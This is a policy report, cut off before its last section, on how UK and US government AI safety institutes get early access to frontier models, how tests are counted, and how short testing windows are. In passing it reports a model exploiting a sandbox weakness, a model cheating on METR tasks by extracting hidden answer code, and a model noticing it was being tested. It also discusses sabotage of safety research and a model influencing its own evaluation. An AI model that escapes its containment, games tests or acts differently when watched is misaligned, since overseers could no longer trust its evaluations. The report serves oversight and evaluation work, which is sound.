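# Pre-deployment model access as a performance indicator for government AI safety institutes

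## What is pre-deployment access, and why are institutes judged by it?

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Pre-deployment access means that an institute can use a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Ministers, journalists and the institutes often treat this access as a measure of how well an institute is doing.

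The two best-known institutes are British and American. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. The US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the center's newest official name as its title, but the center signed its current testing agreements as CAISI. It is less settled who directs the center. By November 2026, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

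### What an institute does with a model

A model is the trained system underneath a product, as GPT-4 is underneath OpenAI's ChatGPT. Institutes mostly test models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. *Safety first?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) pointed out that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is at the frontier, so any count of frontier models depends on the cutoff chosen.

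A developer releases a model by making it available to customers or the public, sometimes in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not make it public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, to receive some models early. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before those partners get it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). So "before release" can mean before the first outside user gets the model or before the general public does, and the two dates may be far apart.

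Safeguards are the training, filters and monitors that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. An evaluation is a planned set of tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. UK AISI's first published evaluation results, from April 2024, covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous action in models that the public could already use. The main finding on safeguards in the institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, was that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, worked.

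To test for dangerous abilities, testers build tasks that cover every stage of a threat, such as a form of cybercrime, and measure how much of it the model can carry out. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools. Testers therefore also work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. In 2024 UK AISI was already putting effort into strong "agents", software that lets a model take many steps towards a goal by itself.

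The findings then go to the developer and to officials, and some reach the public. The AI Security Institute says it works closely with companies to support their decisions about safety, and it also briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. The developer still decides whether and when to release the model.

All of this depends on what the developer handed over, and "access" is a vague word for it. Two institutes can both report pre-deployment access to a model and have had very different things:

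- An institute may see every frontier model or only a few, and the share of qualifying releases that it tests beforehand is its coverage rate.
- The access window, the time between the institute's first use of a model and the model's release, may last months or a few days.
- Testing may start on a checkpoint, a version that the developer saved partway through training, or on a finished model with a launch date already in the diary.
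- The developer may supply the model as customers will get it, or a pre-mitigation version, with the safeguards reduced or removed.
- Testers may have only black-box access, in which they send inputs and read outputs, or they may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) and study its inner workings.

### The Bletchley pledge and the dispute over it

The idea that companies owed the British government early access predates the institute. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would offer UK researchers early access to new models, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. That November, Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where he launched the institute. He also presented what he called a "historic agreement" there on testing models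 before and after release, according to the UK government's press release of 2 November, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

The text behind the announcement is much weaker. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's publication of the chair's statement from the session, records that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies "recognised the importance" of working together on testing the next generation of models. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. None of the companies promised in the statement to give UK AISI any model. The statement also gives governments a role in seeing that outside evaluations happen for models "developed within their countries", which for most of the companies present meant the United States. It adds that countries where a model is in use keep their own responsibility to protect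 their citizens.

Ministers continued to describe this as a deal. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state responsible, told MPs in December that companies had "voluntarily signed up" to a "landmark agreement" on pre-deployment testing (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, transcript of *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). When an MP asked whether testing had begun, she said that the institute had evaluated some earlier models and that the next generation was not yet ready.

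In April 2024 the news outlet Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model then open to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules. Others at the developers mentioned leaks of trade secrets and delays to launches.

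Readers who commented on the newsletter were not sure whether anyone had broken a promise. One suspected that no firm commitment had ever existed. Another went through the press release and accounts of Sunak's speech, including a news report in which Sunak listed Meta among companies that had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave. That reader concluded that there had probably been a handshake agreement, and that the companies had violated its spirit but no specific written commitment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to pre-release access before the summit. Meta is not on that list or on the one Sunak gave at London Tech Week. A handshake agreement seems the most plausible explanation, since it fits both the politicians' confidence and the lack of detail in the published text. If that is what happened, nobody outside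 can check the companies' conduct against agreed terms.

UK AISI's May 2024 account is compatible with Politico's. The institute said it had tested one frontier model before deployment, which it did not name, and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on further tests.

### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024, the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

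On 5 May 2026, under its new name and a new administration, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who called the two older agreements "ongoing" under "updated MOUs". CAISI then had agreements with five developers, but not with Meta, which had been at Bletchley.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before they are public, assess them again afterwards and do related research. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the testing can happen in classified settings. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, though the agreements may not require it. The stated aims are to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and give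 the government a clear view of what the models can do and how the US compares with other countries.

None of this obliges a developer to wait for a result. Access is voluntary in both countries. In Britain it depends on the companies' goodwill, and in the US on agreements that CAISI's 2025 mandate describes as voluntary, according to SSTI, an American innovation-policy group. The newer American measures are voluntary too. The June 2026 executive order asks developers to take part. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The accord that six companies signed at the end of that month also consists of voluntary commitments, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Governments can also obstruct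 access. The Trump administration for a time asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, but had dropped the request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

An agreement to give access does not guarantee a test. The developer must have a new model, decide that the agreement covers it, and hand it over in a usable form with some time left before launch. The institute then needs staff and test material ready for that model. The process can stop at any of these points, as it did in Britain, where the institute had one pre-deployment test to report half a year after Bletchley. Readers also can't tell from five signatures in Washington how many models CAISI tested, which is why NIST's announcement gives a separate figure of "more than 40" completed evaluations.

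### Why access became the yardstick

Sunak argued that an institute was needed because safety testing should be independent. Until then, he said at Bletchley, only the companies had tested new models for safety, and "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". An outside tester who first sees a model on release day can criticise it but can do little to prevent harm from it, so early access was part of the promise from the start.

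UK AISI's first official target, set in the Bletchley statement, was to build its evaluation process in time for the next generation of models. This measured readiness rather than access. The emphasis seems to have shifted once the institute was ready and the models did not come. In May 2024 the Commons science committee was worried by suggestions that developers had withheld unreleased models. If true, the committee wrote in a report quoted by Computer Weekly, this "would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". It also asked the government to name the models tested. In a press release carried by Wired-Gov, the committee described pre-deployment testing as an intended "major focus" of the institute's work.

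Institutes are also judged by access because outsiders can see little else. UK AISI and CAISI cannot block a release, so they have no public record of approvals, refusals and conditions as a medicines regulator does, and much of what their testers find may be confidential or classified. But a reporter can ask a press office whether a company handed over a model before launch, which is a yes-or-no question. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) is typical of the coverage and uses Mythos as its example of UK AISI's work. The institute was the only government body outside the US to get the model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement. Sunak was still using the homework comparison in an interview for the same article.

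An indicator is something people can count and use to judge what they cannot observe directly. The public wants to know whether an institute makes AI safer, and the number of models it tests before release is used as an indicator of that.

How well a performance indicator reflects an institute's success depends on whether it counts activity, results or effects. A fire inspectorate's activity is its inspections, its results are the blocked exits it finds and gets cleared, and its effect is the deaths it prevents. For an AI institute, the activity is the tests it runs, the results are the faults it finds and the developer fixes, and the effect is the harm it prevents. More inspections do not guarantee fewer deaths, since inspectors may visit the safest buildings or find faults that the owners ignore.

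The number of models an institute has tested measures its activity, while the number it had access to measures only its means of doing that work. UK AISI's own website lists pre-deployment access as a resource, alongside £66 million a year in funding and priority use of government supercomputers. The 2024 jailbreak finding was only a partial result, because the testers found a fault but the progress report does not record whether any developer repaired it. The effect of such work is even harder to establish, because if a developer repairs a safeguard and no attack follows, there may never have been an attack to prevent.

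## How many models were tested before release, and out of how many?

The UK and US governments both publish running totals of their institutes' tests, but neither is a count of models tested before release. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* (November 2024) that the institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year. Since October 2025 the UK figure has been "over 30". In the US, CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations by 5 May 2026.

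To learn about access from these totals, a reader would have to exclude tests done after release, count repeated tests of the same model once, and compare the result with the number of models released. The totals don't include the breakdown needed to do this.

### What the totals mix together

Some of UK AISI's first 16 models were already public when the institute tested them. By three weeks before Ilott and Leung wrote, the institute had published results for four large language models and carried out "several" pre-deployment tests, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The four were probably the public models from its April 2024 exercise. Even if "several" means six or seven, that leaves five or six of the 16 unaccounted for. Most of those were probably public too, because the institute periodically ran its tests on sets of available models to get baselines.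 A new model's score on a hacking task is hard to interpret without older models' scores for comparison, so preparing to test one unreleased model can add several released ones to the total.

The tests also vary widely in size. Ilott and Leung describe automated benchmarks that put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick assessment, sessions in which threat experts probe a model in depth, and "human uplift" studies, in which ordinary users attempt parts of a harmful task with and without AI, much as in a randomised trial. A model adds one to the total whether it went through all of these tests or only the automated benchmarks.

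The "over 30" figure covers a longer period. The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into "more than 30 frontier systems" and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. UK AISI did not exist until November 2023, so it can't have tested the earliest of these before release. It also tests some models that anyone can download, and those tests are not evidence that a developer gave the institute special access.

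CAISI's total counts evaluations rather than models. Testing one model for cyber attacks and again for biology might count as one evaluation or two, and a single evaluation might compare several models. NIST writes of "more than 40 such evaluations" directly after a sentence that covers evaluations before release, assessments after release and "other research", and "such" could refer to all three. Some of the models were still unreleased in May 2026, and any that are never released can't be counted in a share of releases.

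Assessments of Chinese models make the American figure even harder to interpret. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's index of its posts. NIST had already announced its total by then, but the assessment illustrates the problem. The five developers known to have testing agreements with CAISI are all American. Assessing a Chinese model takes skill and may be very useful to officials who want to know how far ahead American companies are, but it doesn't show whether American developers hand over models early. If NIST adds such assessments to its running total, each counts as much as a classified test of an unreleased American model.

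The British and American totals can't be added together without risking double-counting. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both before release, and each institute could fairly include both models in its own total.

### Nine months of "over 30"

Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the science and technology department, said in a written answer to Parliament on 28 October 2025 that UK AISI had tested "over 30 models from leading AI companies" since November 2023 (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Narayan said the institute tests models "both pre and post deployment".

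A government reply soon omitted that qualification. On 10 November, a member of the Lords asked how the government was making sure that companies tested models robustly before deployment. Lloyd (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government on 24 November that UK AISI had tested "over 30 models", naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The next sentence of the reply was about changes to models "before deployment". A reader would easily conclude that all the tests came before release, although nothing in the reply is false.

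In December the AI Security Institute used the figure in its trends report, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and in *Our 2025 year in review*, by its director, Adam Beaumont (2025). The review puts the figure under a heading about testing more frontier systems "than ever before", but the figure is a running total, which rises whenever the institute tests another model. If Beaumont meant that the institute tested more models in 2025 than in its first year, it would have needed to test at least 17 in 2025, which the published totals allow but don't establish.

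Narayan (2026) repeated Lloyd's two sentences word for word in *Artificial Intelligence* on 28 April 2026. On 14 July, DSIT (2026), the institute's parent department, published its annual report for the year to 31 March. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, wrote in the report that the institute "has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models" and had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. The figure appears without a starting date in a paragraph about the year's work, so a new reader could mistake a total covering more than two years for a single year's output.

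"Over 30" means at least 31, so UK AISI added at least 15 models between November 2024 and October 2025, roughly its first-year pace. After that, the figure is nearly useless as a measure of activity. "Over 30" would be true at the end of March 2026 whether the institute had kept testing 16 models a year and reached about 38, or had stopped in October and stayed at about 31.

UK AISI clearly kept testing models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by May 2026 the institute had cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, all newer than Narayan's first answer. If the October total was at least 31, the May total was at least 35. The official figure most likely stayed the same because civil servants reused an approved sentence, which would explain the identical wording in November and April. If so, the unchanged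 figure reflects how departments draft answers more than how much the institute tested.

DSIT does not treat the number of models tested as a formal indicator. Its annual report lists the institute's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the percentage of adults who report potentially harmful online content in a four-week period. The permanent secretary cites the number as an achievement, without a definition or a target. Outsiders can't reproduce the count because the government has declined to say which models it includes.

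### What counts as one model

Developers rarely release one model at a time under one name, so counting releases requires rules. The rules proposed here are meant to ensure that each new underlying model is counted once and that an institute gets credit only for tests it ran before outsiders could use that model.

Two products may be one model. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, as two configurations of a single new model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos goes to a small number of trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of a Lords debate, records a minister saying that UK AISI had tested both before launch. The institute may well have done two substantial pieces of work, since the safeguards differ, but the two products count as one release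 when measuring coverage.

Models released in several sizes are harder to count. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and followed it on 22 September with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative, and GPT-6 Luna, which is faster and cheaper still. All three appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. If each size counted separately, an institute that tested only Astra would have covered a third of the GPT-6 family, and a developer that sells many sizes would weigh more in the total than one that sells a single model. It seems better to count the family once, under its most capable member. The family would then count as tested only if the institute had tested that member, because a test of Luna would show little about the most that Astra can do.

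An update counts as a new release if the developer has changed the underlying model, even if the name stays the same. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the two institutes tested in 2024 kept its predecessor's name, but it should count separately. A new product built on an existing model should not count as a new release. For example, a week after Sol and Luna, OpenAI added "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra, to the same system card. Such products may still be worth testing. UK AISI's list of changes that could justify another test includes new tools such as web search, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and letting customers fine-tune a model. These repeat tests are worth reporting, but as work on a release that the institute has already covered.

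Multiple checkpoints of the same model also count as one release. In November 2025, UK AISI published its work on a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, and it would still have covered only one release if it had tested five snapshots.

The release date should be the day the first outside partner gets the model, even if the public never does. Claude Mythos Preview, according to its system card, went only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, but those partners were outside Anthropic and used it on real systems. If only public release counted, a developer could give a model to hundreds of firms and an institute could still claim a pre-deployment test months later.

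Early access to a model does not guarantee that it was tested before release. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product launched in July 2025 that carries out tasks on a computer. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a third-party summary of an OpenAI update, reports that CAISI used this access to understand how the system was built and did its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) on the released version. If the summary is right, the red-teaming was a post-deployment test. The early access was still useful because testers who already know a system can attack it sooner.

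### The coverage rate

With rules like these, the coverage rate becomes a simple fraction:

coverage rate = qualifying releases tested before release ÷ all qualifying releases in the same period

Every release in the numerator must also appear in the denominator. A model that CAISI tests but the developer never releases therefore counts in neither, and a model tested in March and released in April counts toward April.

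Suppose an institute reports 30 tests over some period. Twenty were of models already released, which leaves 10. Three of those 10 were of variants of one release, such as two sizes and a checkpoint, so they count as one. That makes 8 distinct releases (10 − 3 + 1). If developers made 20 qualifying releases in the period, including all 8 of these, coverage is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. Comparing all 30 tests with the 20 releases would wrongly suggest that the institute had tested everything. Removing the post-release tests without merging the variants would give 50%.

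The most debatable question is which models count as "qualifying". UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best general abilities of the time. One proxy for this is the computing power used in training. The institute acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems.

Whether Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, counts toward the total depends on how the rule is worded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as the company's most capable Sonnet-class model but says it does not advance the company's frontier compared with the larger Opus and Mythos models. A rule that counts only models that set a new high in capability would exclude Sonnet 5, while one that counts any model near the frontier might include it. An argument for including it is that cheaper models can reach more people, but an institute with limited staff should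 probably spend their time on the strongest model. Either rule is defensible if the institute fixes it before counting. If five models of this kind joined the 20 in the example and the institute had tested none of them, coverage would fall from 40% to 32% without any change in its work.

The same question applies to Chinese developers on a larger scale. In July 2026 UK AISI found that two recent downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Whether a model half a year behind is "near" the frontier is a matter of judgement. If five of the 20 releases came from Chinese developers who gave the institute no early access, its rate could be at most 75%. Its rate among the other developers would be 8 of 15, or 53%.

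Both rates are useful. The 53% rate measures how well the institute's arrangements work with companies that might cooperate, while the 40% rate is closer to what the public needs to know, because people can use all 20 models.

Even a well-defined rate gives every release equal weight. An institute that tested 19 of 20 models would score 95% even if the model it missed was the most dangerous one.

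### Known tests, release by release

The official totals don't name the models, so the evidence for particular releases is scattered across system cards, institute posts, parliamentary answers and the press. The table below covers releases from July 2025 to September 2026. "Tested" means that the source reports a test by an institute before release, and "not tested" means that it reports that the institute did not get the model in time. "Not disclosed" means that the source does not establish whether an institute tested the model before release. Another document may do so, and the entry is not evidence that no test took place.

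The table's sources include Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a critical article about UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5, and Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The table also cites Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, quoting the testing firm Artificial Analysis on Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The firm placed Muse Spark above GPT-6 Astra in its general index, so Muse Spark belongs in any list of frontier releases.

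| Release | Institute test before release | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent | CAISI: access before, red-teaming after | BrainAI Pro |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 | UK AISI: not disclosed | Cyber score public by May 2026, test date not given (Digital Watch) |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | UK AISI: tested | Institute could not verify the final configuration (Transformer) |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI: tested | Alignment results in the system card (OpenAI) |
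| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and Luna | UK AISI: not disclosed | The institute's alignment results in the shared card concern Astra (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI: not disclosed | Alignment tests public by November 2025, order not given (AI Security Institute) |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI: tested | Pre-release snapshot (AI Security Institute) |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI: not disclosed | Cyber tests published; unclear whether they began before partners had the model (AI Security Institute) |
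| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI: not disclosed | Cyber score public by May 2026, test date not given (Digital Watch) |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | UK AISI: tested | Minister's statement to the Lords (Westminster Brief) |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI: not tested | Anthropic declined (Ticong) |
| Google: Gemini models | Both: not disclosed by release | UK AISI has tested Google DeepMind models (Lloyd); CAISI agreement since May 2026 (NIST) |
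| xAI: Grok models | CAISI: not disclosed by release | Agreement since May 2026 (NIST) |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.3 | Both: not disclosed | Newly released in September 2026 (Willison) |
| DeepSeek: V4-Pro; Z.ai: GLM-5.2 | UK AISI: not disclosed | Cyber tests published July 2026, no early access mentioned (AI Security Institute) |
| Moonshot AI: Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI: not disclosed | Joint cyber assessment, no early access mentioned (AI Security Institute) |

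The entry for GPT-6 Astra relies on a small inference that UK AISI tested the model before release. OpenAI published the system card on the day it released the model, and the card includes a section on UK AISI's findings. The card's change log does not list that section as a later addition, so it must have been in the original version.

The table gives rough limits on UK AISI's coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the rules above, it lists ten distinct releases from the two companies, excluding ChatGPT Agent because it is a product and counting Sol, Luna and Astra as one release. The institute tested four of the ten before release and left one untested. For the other five, it is unclear whether testing came before or after release, so the institute tested between 40% and 90% of the ten before release.

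The true figure is probably in the upper half of that range, since UK AISI has worked with both companies since 2024 and a press office has more reason to publicise a test than to record exactly when it began. But the ten releases are a skewed sample, as most are in the table only because the institute published something about them. A complete list would include frontier models that no institute has mentioned, and each would lower the minimum. Adding Muse Spark 1.3 alone would lower it to 4 of 11, or 36%.

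No similar estimate is possible for CAISI. The table lists it as testing only two named releases, ChatGPT Agent and Kimi K3, compared with its total of more than 40 evaluations, and neither entry establishes that it tested a finished model before release. CAISI's work may be far more extensive than the table suggests, since NIST says that it has tested models that are still secret, but outsiders cannot yet verify how extensive. They also cannot verify the extent of either institute's testing of Google and xAI models, because the announcements and answers cited here show that the companies cooperate but do not link a test to any particular Gemini or Grok model.

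The "not tested" entry applies only to UK AISI. At least one outside partner did examine Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that this partner, which its summary does not name, found the model exploiting a weakness in a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain a model during tests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, so a single refusal affected both a product in general use and a restricted one.

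Releases counted as "tested" also differ in what was tested. The section on UK AISI's alignment work in the Astra card covers two sets of simulations, one of attacks on outside software projects and one of sabotage in AI safety research. The institute tested GPT-5.5 before release, but OpenAI then changed the safeguards to address a problem, and the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the change had worked. A coverage rate would still count GPT-5.5 as tested.

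## How many days did testers have, and was that enough?

A model counts as tested before release whether the testers had it for a month or for three days. Developers and testers often don't publish how long the testers had access. When they do publish a figure, it may cover the whole access window or only the time spent testing.

### Calendar days and usable days

The access window, from first use to release, is counted in calendar days, and testers can't use all of them. They first have to connect the model to their own test software, get accounts working, and make sure that a low score comes from the model and not from a bug. The days that remain are usable days. The developer may also send a newer checkpoint partway through, and only the usable days after the last change go to the version that customers will get:

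usable days = access window − days lost to set-up, faults and reporting

final-version days = usable days after the released version arrives

A press release could accurately report 10 days of pre-deployment access even if testers had much less time with the version that was released. If set-up takes the first 2 days, 8 remain for testing. If the developer then sends a new checkpoint at the start of day 7 and releases that one, testers will have spent days 3 to 6 on a model the public will never use, and will have only 4 days for the final version. If the developer also wants the findings 2 days before launch, so that someone can read them, testers have 6 usable days, only 2 of them with the final version.

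Testing an older checkpoint is still useful, because the testers have fixed their software by the time they get a newer one, and many results carry over. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that UK AISI tested an early snapshot and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. But that check adds work, and the card does not include how long it took.

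Weekends also limit what testers can do, because automated tests can keep running but most of the experts who interpret the results are off work. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception and hidden goals, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January and a second on Monday 26 January.

### The durations on record

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing durations that developers and testers stated for models up to April 2026. An AI model did much of the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The post quotes its sources, and its entries for UK AISI and Apollo on Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card. The table gives the entries for 2025 and 2026. METR, which appears often, is an American nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their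 own. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological threats.

| Release | Tester | Stated time | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work fell in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | OpenAI gives the first figure, METR the second |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing | First checkpoint 10 July, preliminary results 1 August, release 7 August |
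| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft | "Several weeks" | Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Prompt-injection testers | 2 weeks | Tested for hidden instructions in text the model reads |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Under 1 week | Access 22 September, release 29 September |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo | Under 1 week | Anthropic acknowledged the short notice |
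| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | First checkpoint 4 November, preliminary findings 14 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing began 13 November, release 24 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1-week window | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1-week window | Days of testing not stated |
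| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Not stated | Checkpoints 24 and 26 January, release 5 February |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints, 2–9 April |

Only five of these durations are for tests by government institutes, all of them on Anthropic models. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, but the list gives durations for only three of its tests, two of which came after that date. The list gives none for either institute's work on OpenAI, Google or xAI models. miclchen warns that the models with published durations may not be typical.

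METR has been more open. The index of evaluations in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists eight that METR has done in partnership with developers since January 2025, and gives durations for five. But METR's June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) lists the versions and documents that OpenAI supplied without saying how many days testers had.

The dates also raise the minimum estimate of UK AISI's coverage from 40% to 55%, or 6 of 11 OpenAI and Anthropic releases. The institute had Sonnet 4.5 before release, which was unclear from the earlier evidence, and it also tested Opus 4.6.

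The rows need careful comparison because access time and testing time can differ. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, but tested for three weeks and delivered preliminary results six days before launch. UK AISI's 8 days on Opus 4.5 cover only testing, within a window of at least 11 days. They are probably calendar days, since eight working days from 13 November would have run into launch day. If so, they included six weekdays. CAISI's entry for the same model is the only one that separates the window from the time spent on a particular kind of testing.

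### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing. The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, while testers had only days for o3. Eight people familiar with the matter spoke to the newspaper, according to another summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They described less thorough tests with fewer resources, and some blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

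The newspaper also reported, in a story Windows Central covered, that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is more worrying than the headline figures, because every window in the table with a dated start is less than half that long. Testers in 2022 were inventing their methods as they went, and today's testers can find the same abilities much faster. But that helps mostly with abilities they already know to look for.

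METR had two or three weeks to test o3, which doesn't quite match the "days" in the newspaper's story. OpenAI may have given some groups more time than others. Four months after the story, METR had four weeks with GPT-5, the longest dated window in the table. The published figures therefore don't show a steady decline since early 2025, though they show outside testers getting days or weeks, far less than the six months for GPT-4.

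### What testers leave out

Testers who are short of time can easily cut repeated runs, but they need many attempts to find rare behaviour because a model can behave differently each time it gets the same task. UK AISI looked for signs that Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research, found none, and warned that a model might do so "extremely rarely". If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, testers who run 300 tasks will see no sabotage about three times out of four. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in real work.

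Human uplift studies are mostly impossible in windows this short, because researchers need time to recruit people and grade their work. Anthropic ran an expert uplift trial on Opus 4.6 and found it slightly less helpful than its predecessor. Anthropic could test snapshots throughout training, while CAISI had only one week. An institute with so little time can rely on the developer's trial or run its own after release.

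A short testing period also limits how testers can respond to unexpected results. UK AISI and Apollo both examined Opus 4.6 shortly before launch. UK AISI already had research-sabotage tests and results for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 to compare with. In three working days it produced several useful findings, including that Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for the two older models. Apollo found that the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Getting around this would have required substantial new experiments, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and asked readers to draw no conclusion from its work.

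Three days can therefore be enough to repeat an existing test on a new model, but probably not if the test stops working, which is more likely when the new model differs a lot from the last one.

Testers also need time to read results carefully. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and it did not blame a lack of time. But a hurried tester who didn't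 check for cheating could report the highest figure, which is more than 20 times the standard one.

The developer's own staff face similar pressure. Anthropic says it used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that was testing that same model. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, but judged the risk small for Opus 4.6.

### How much an early stop can hide

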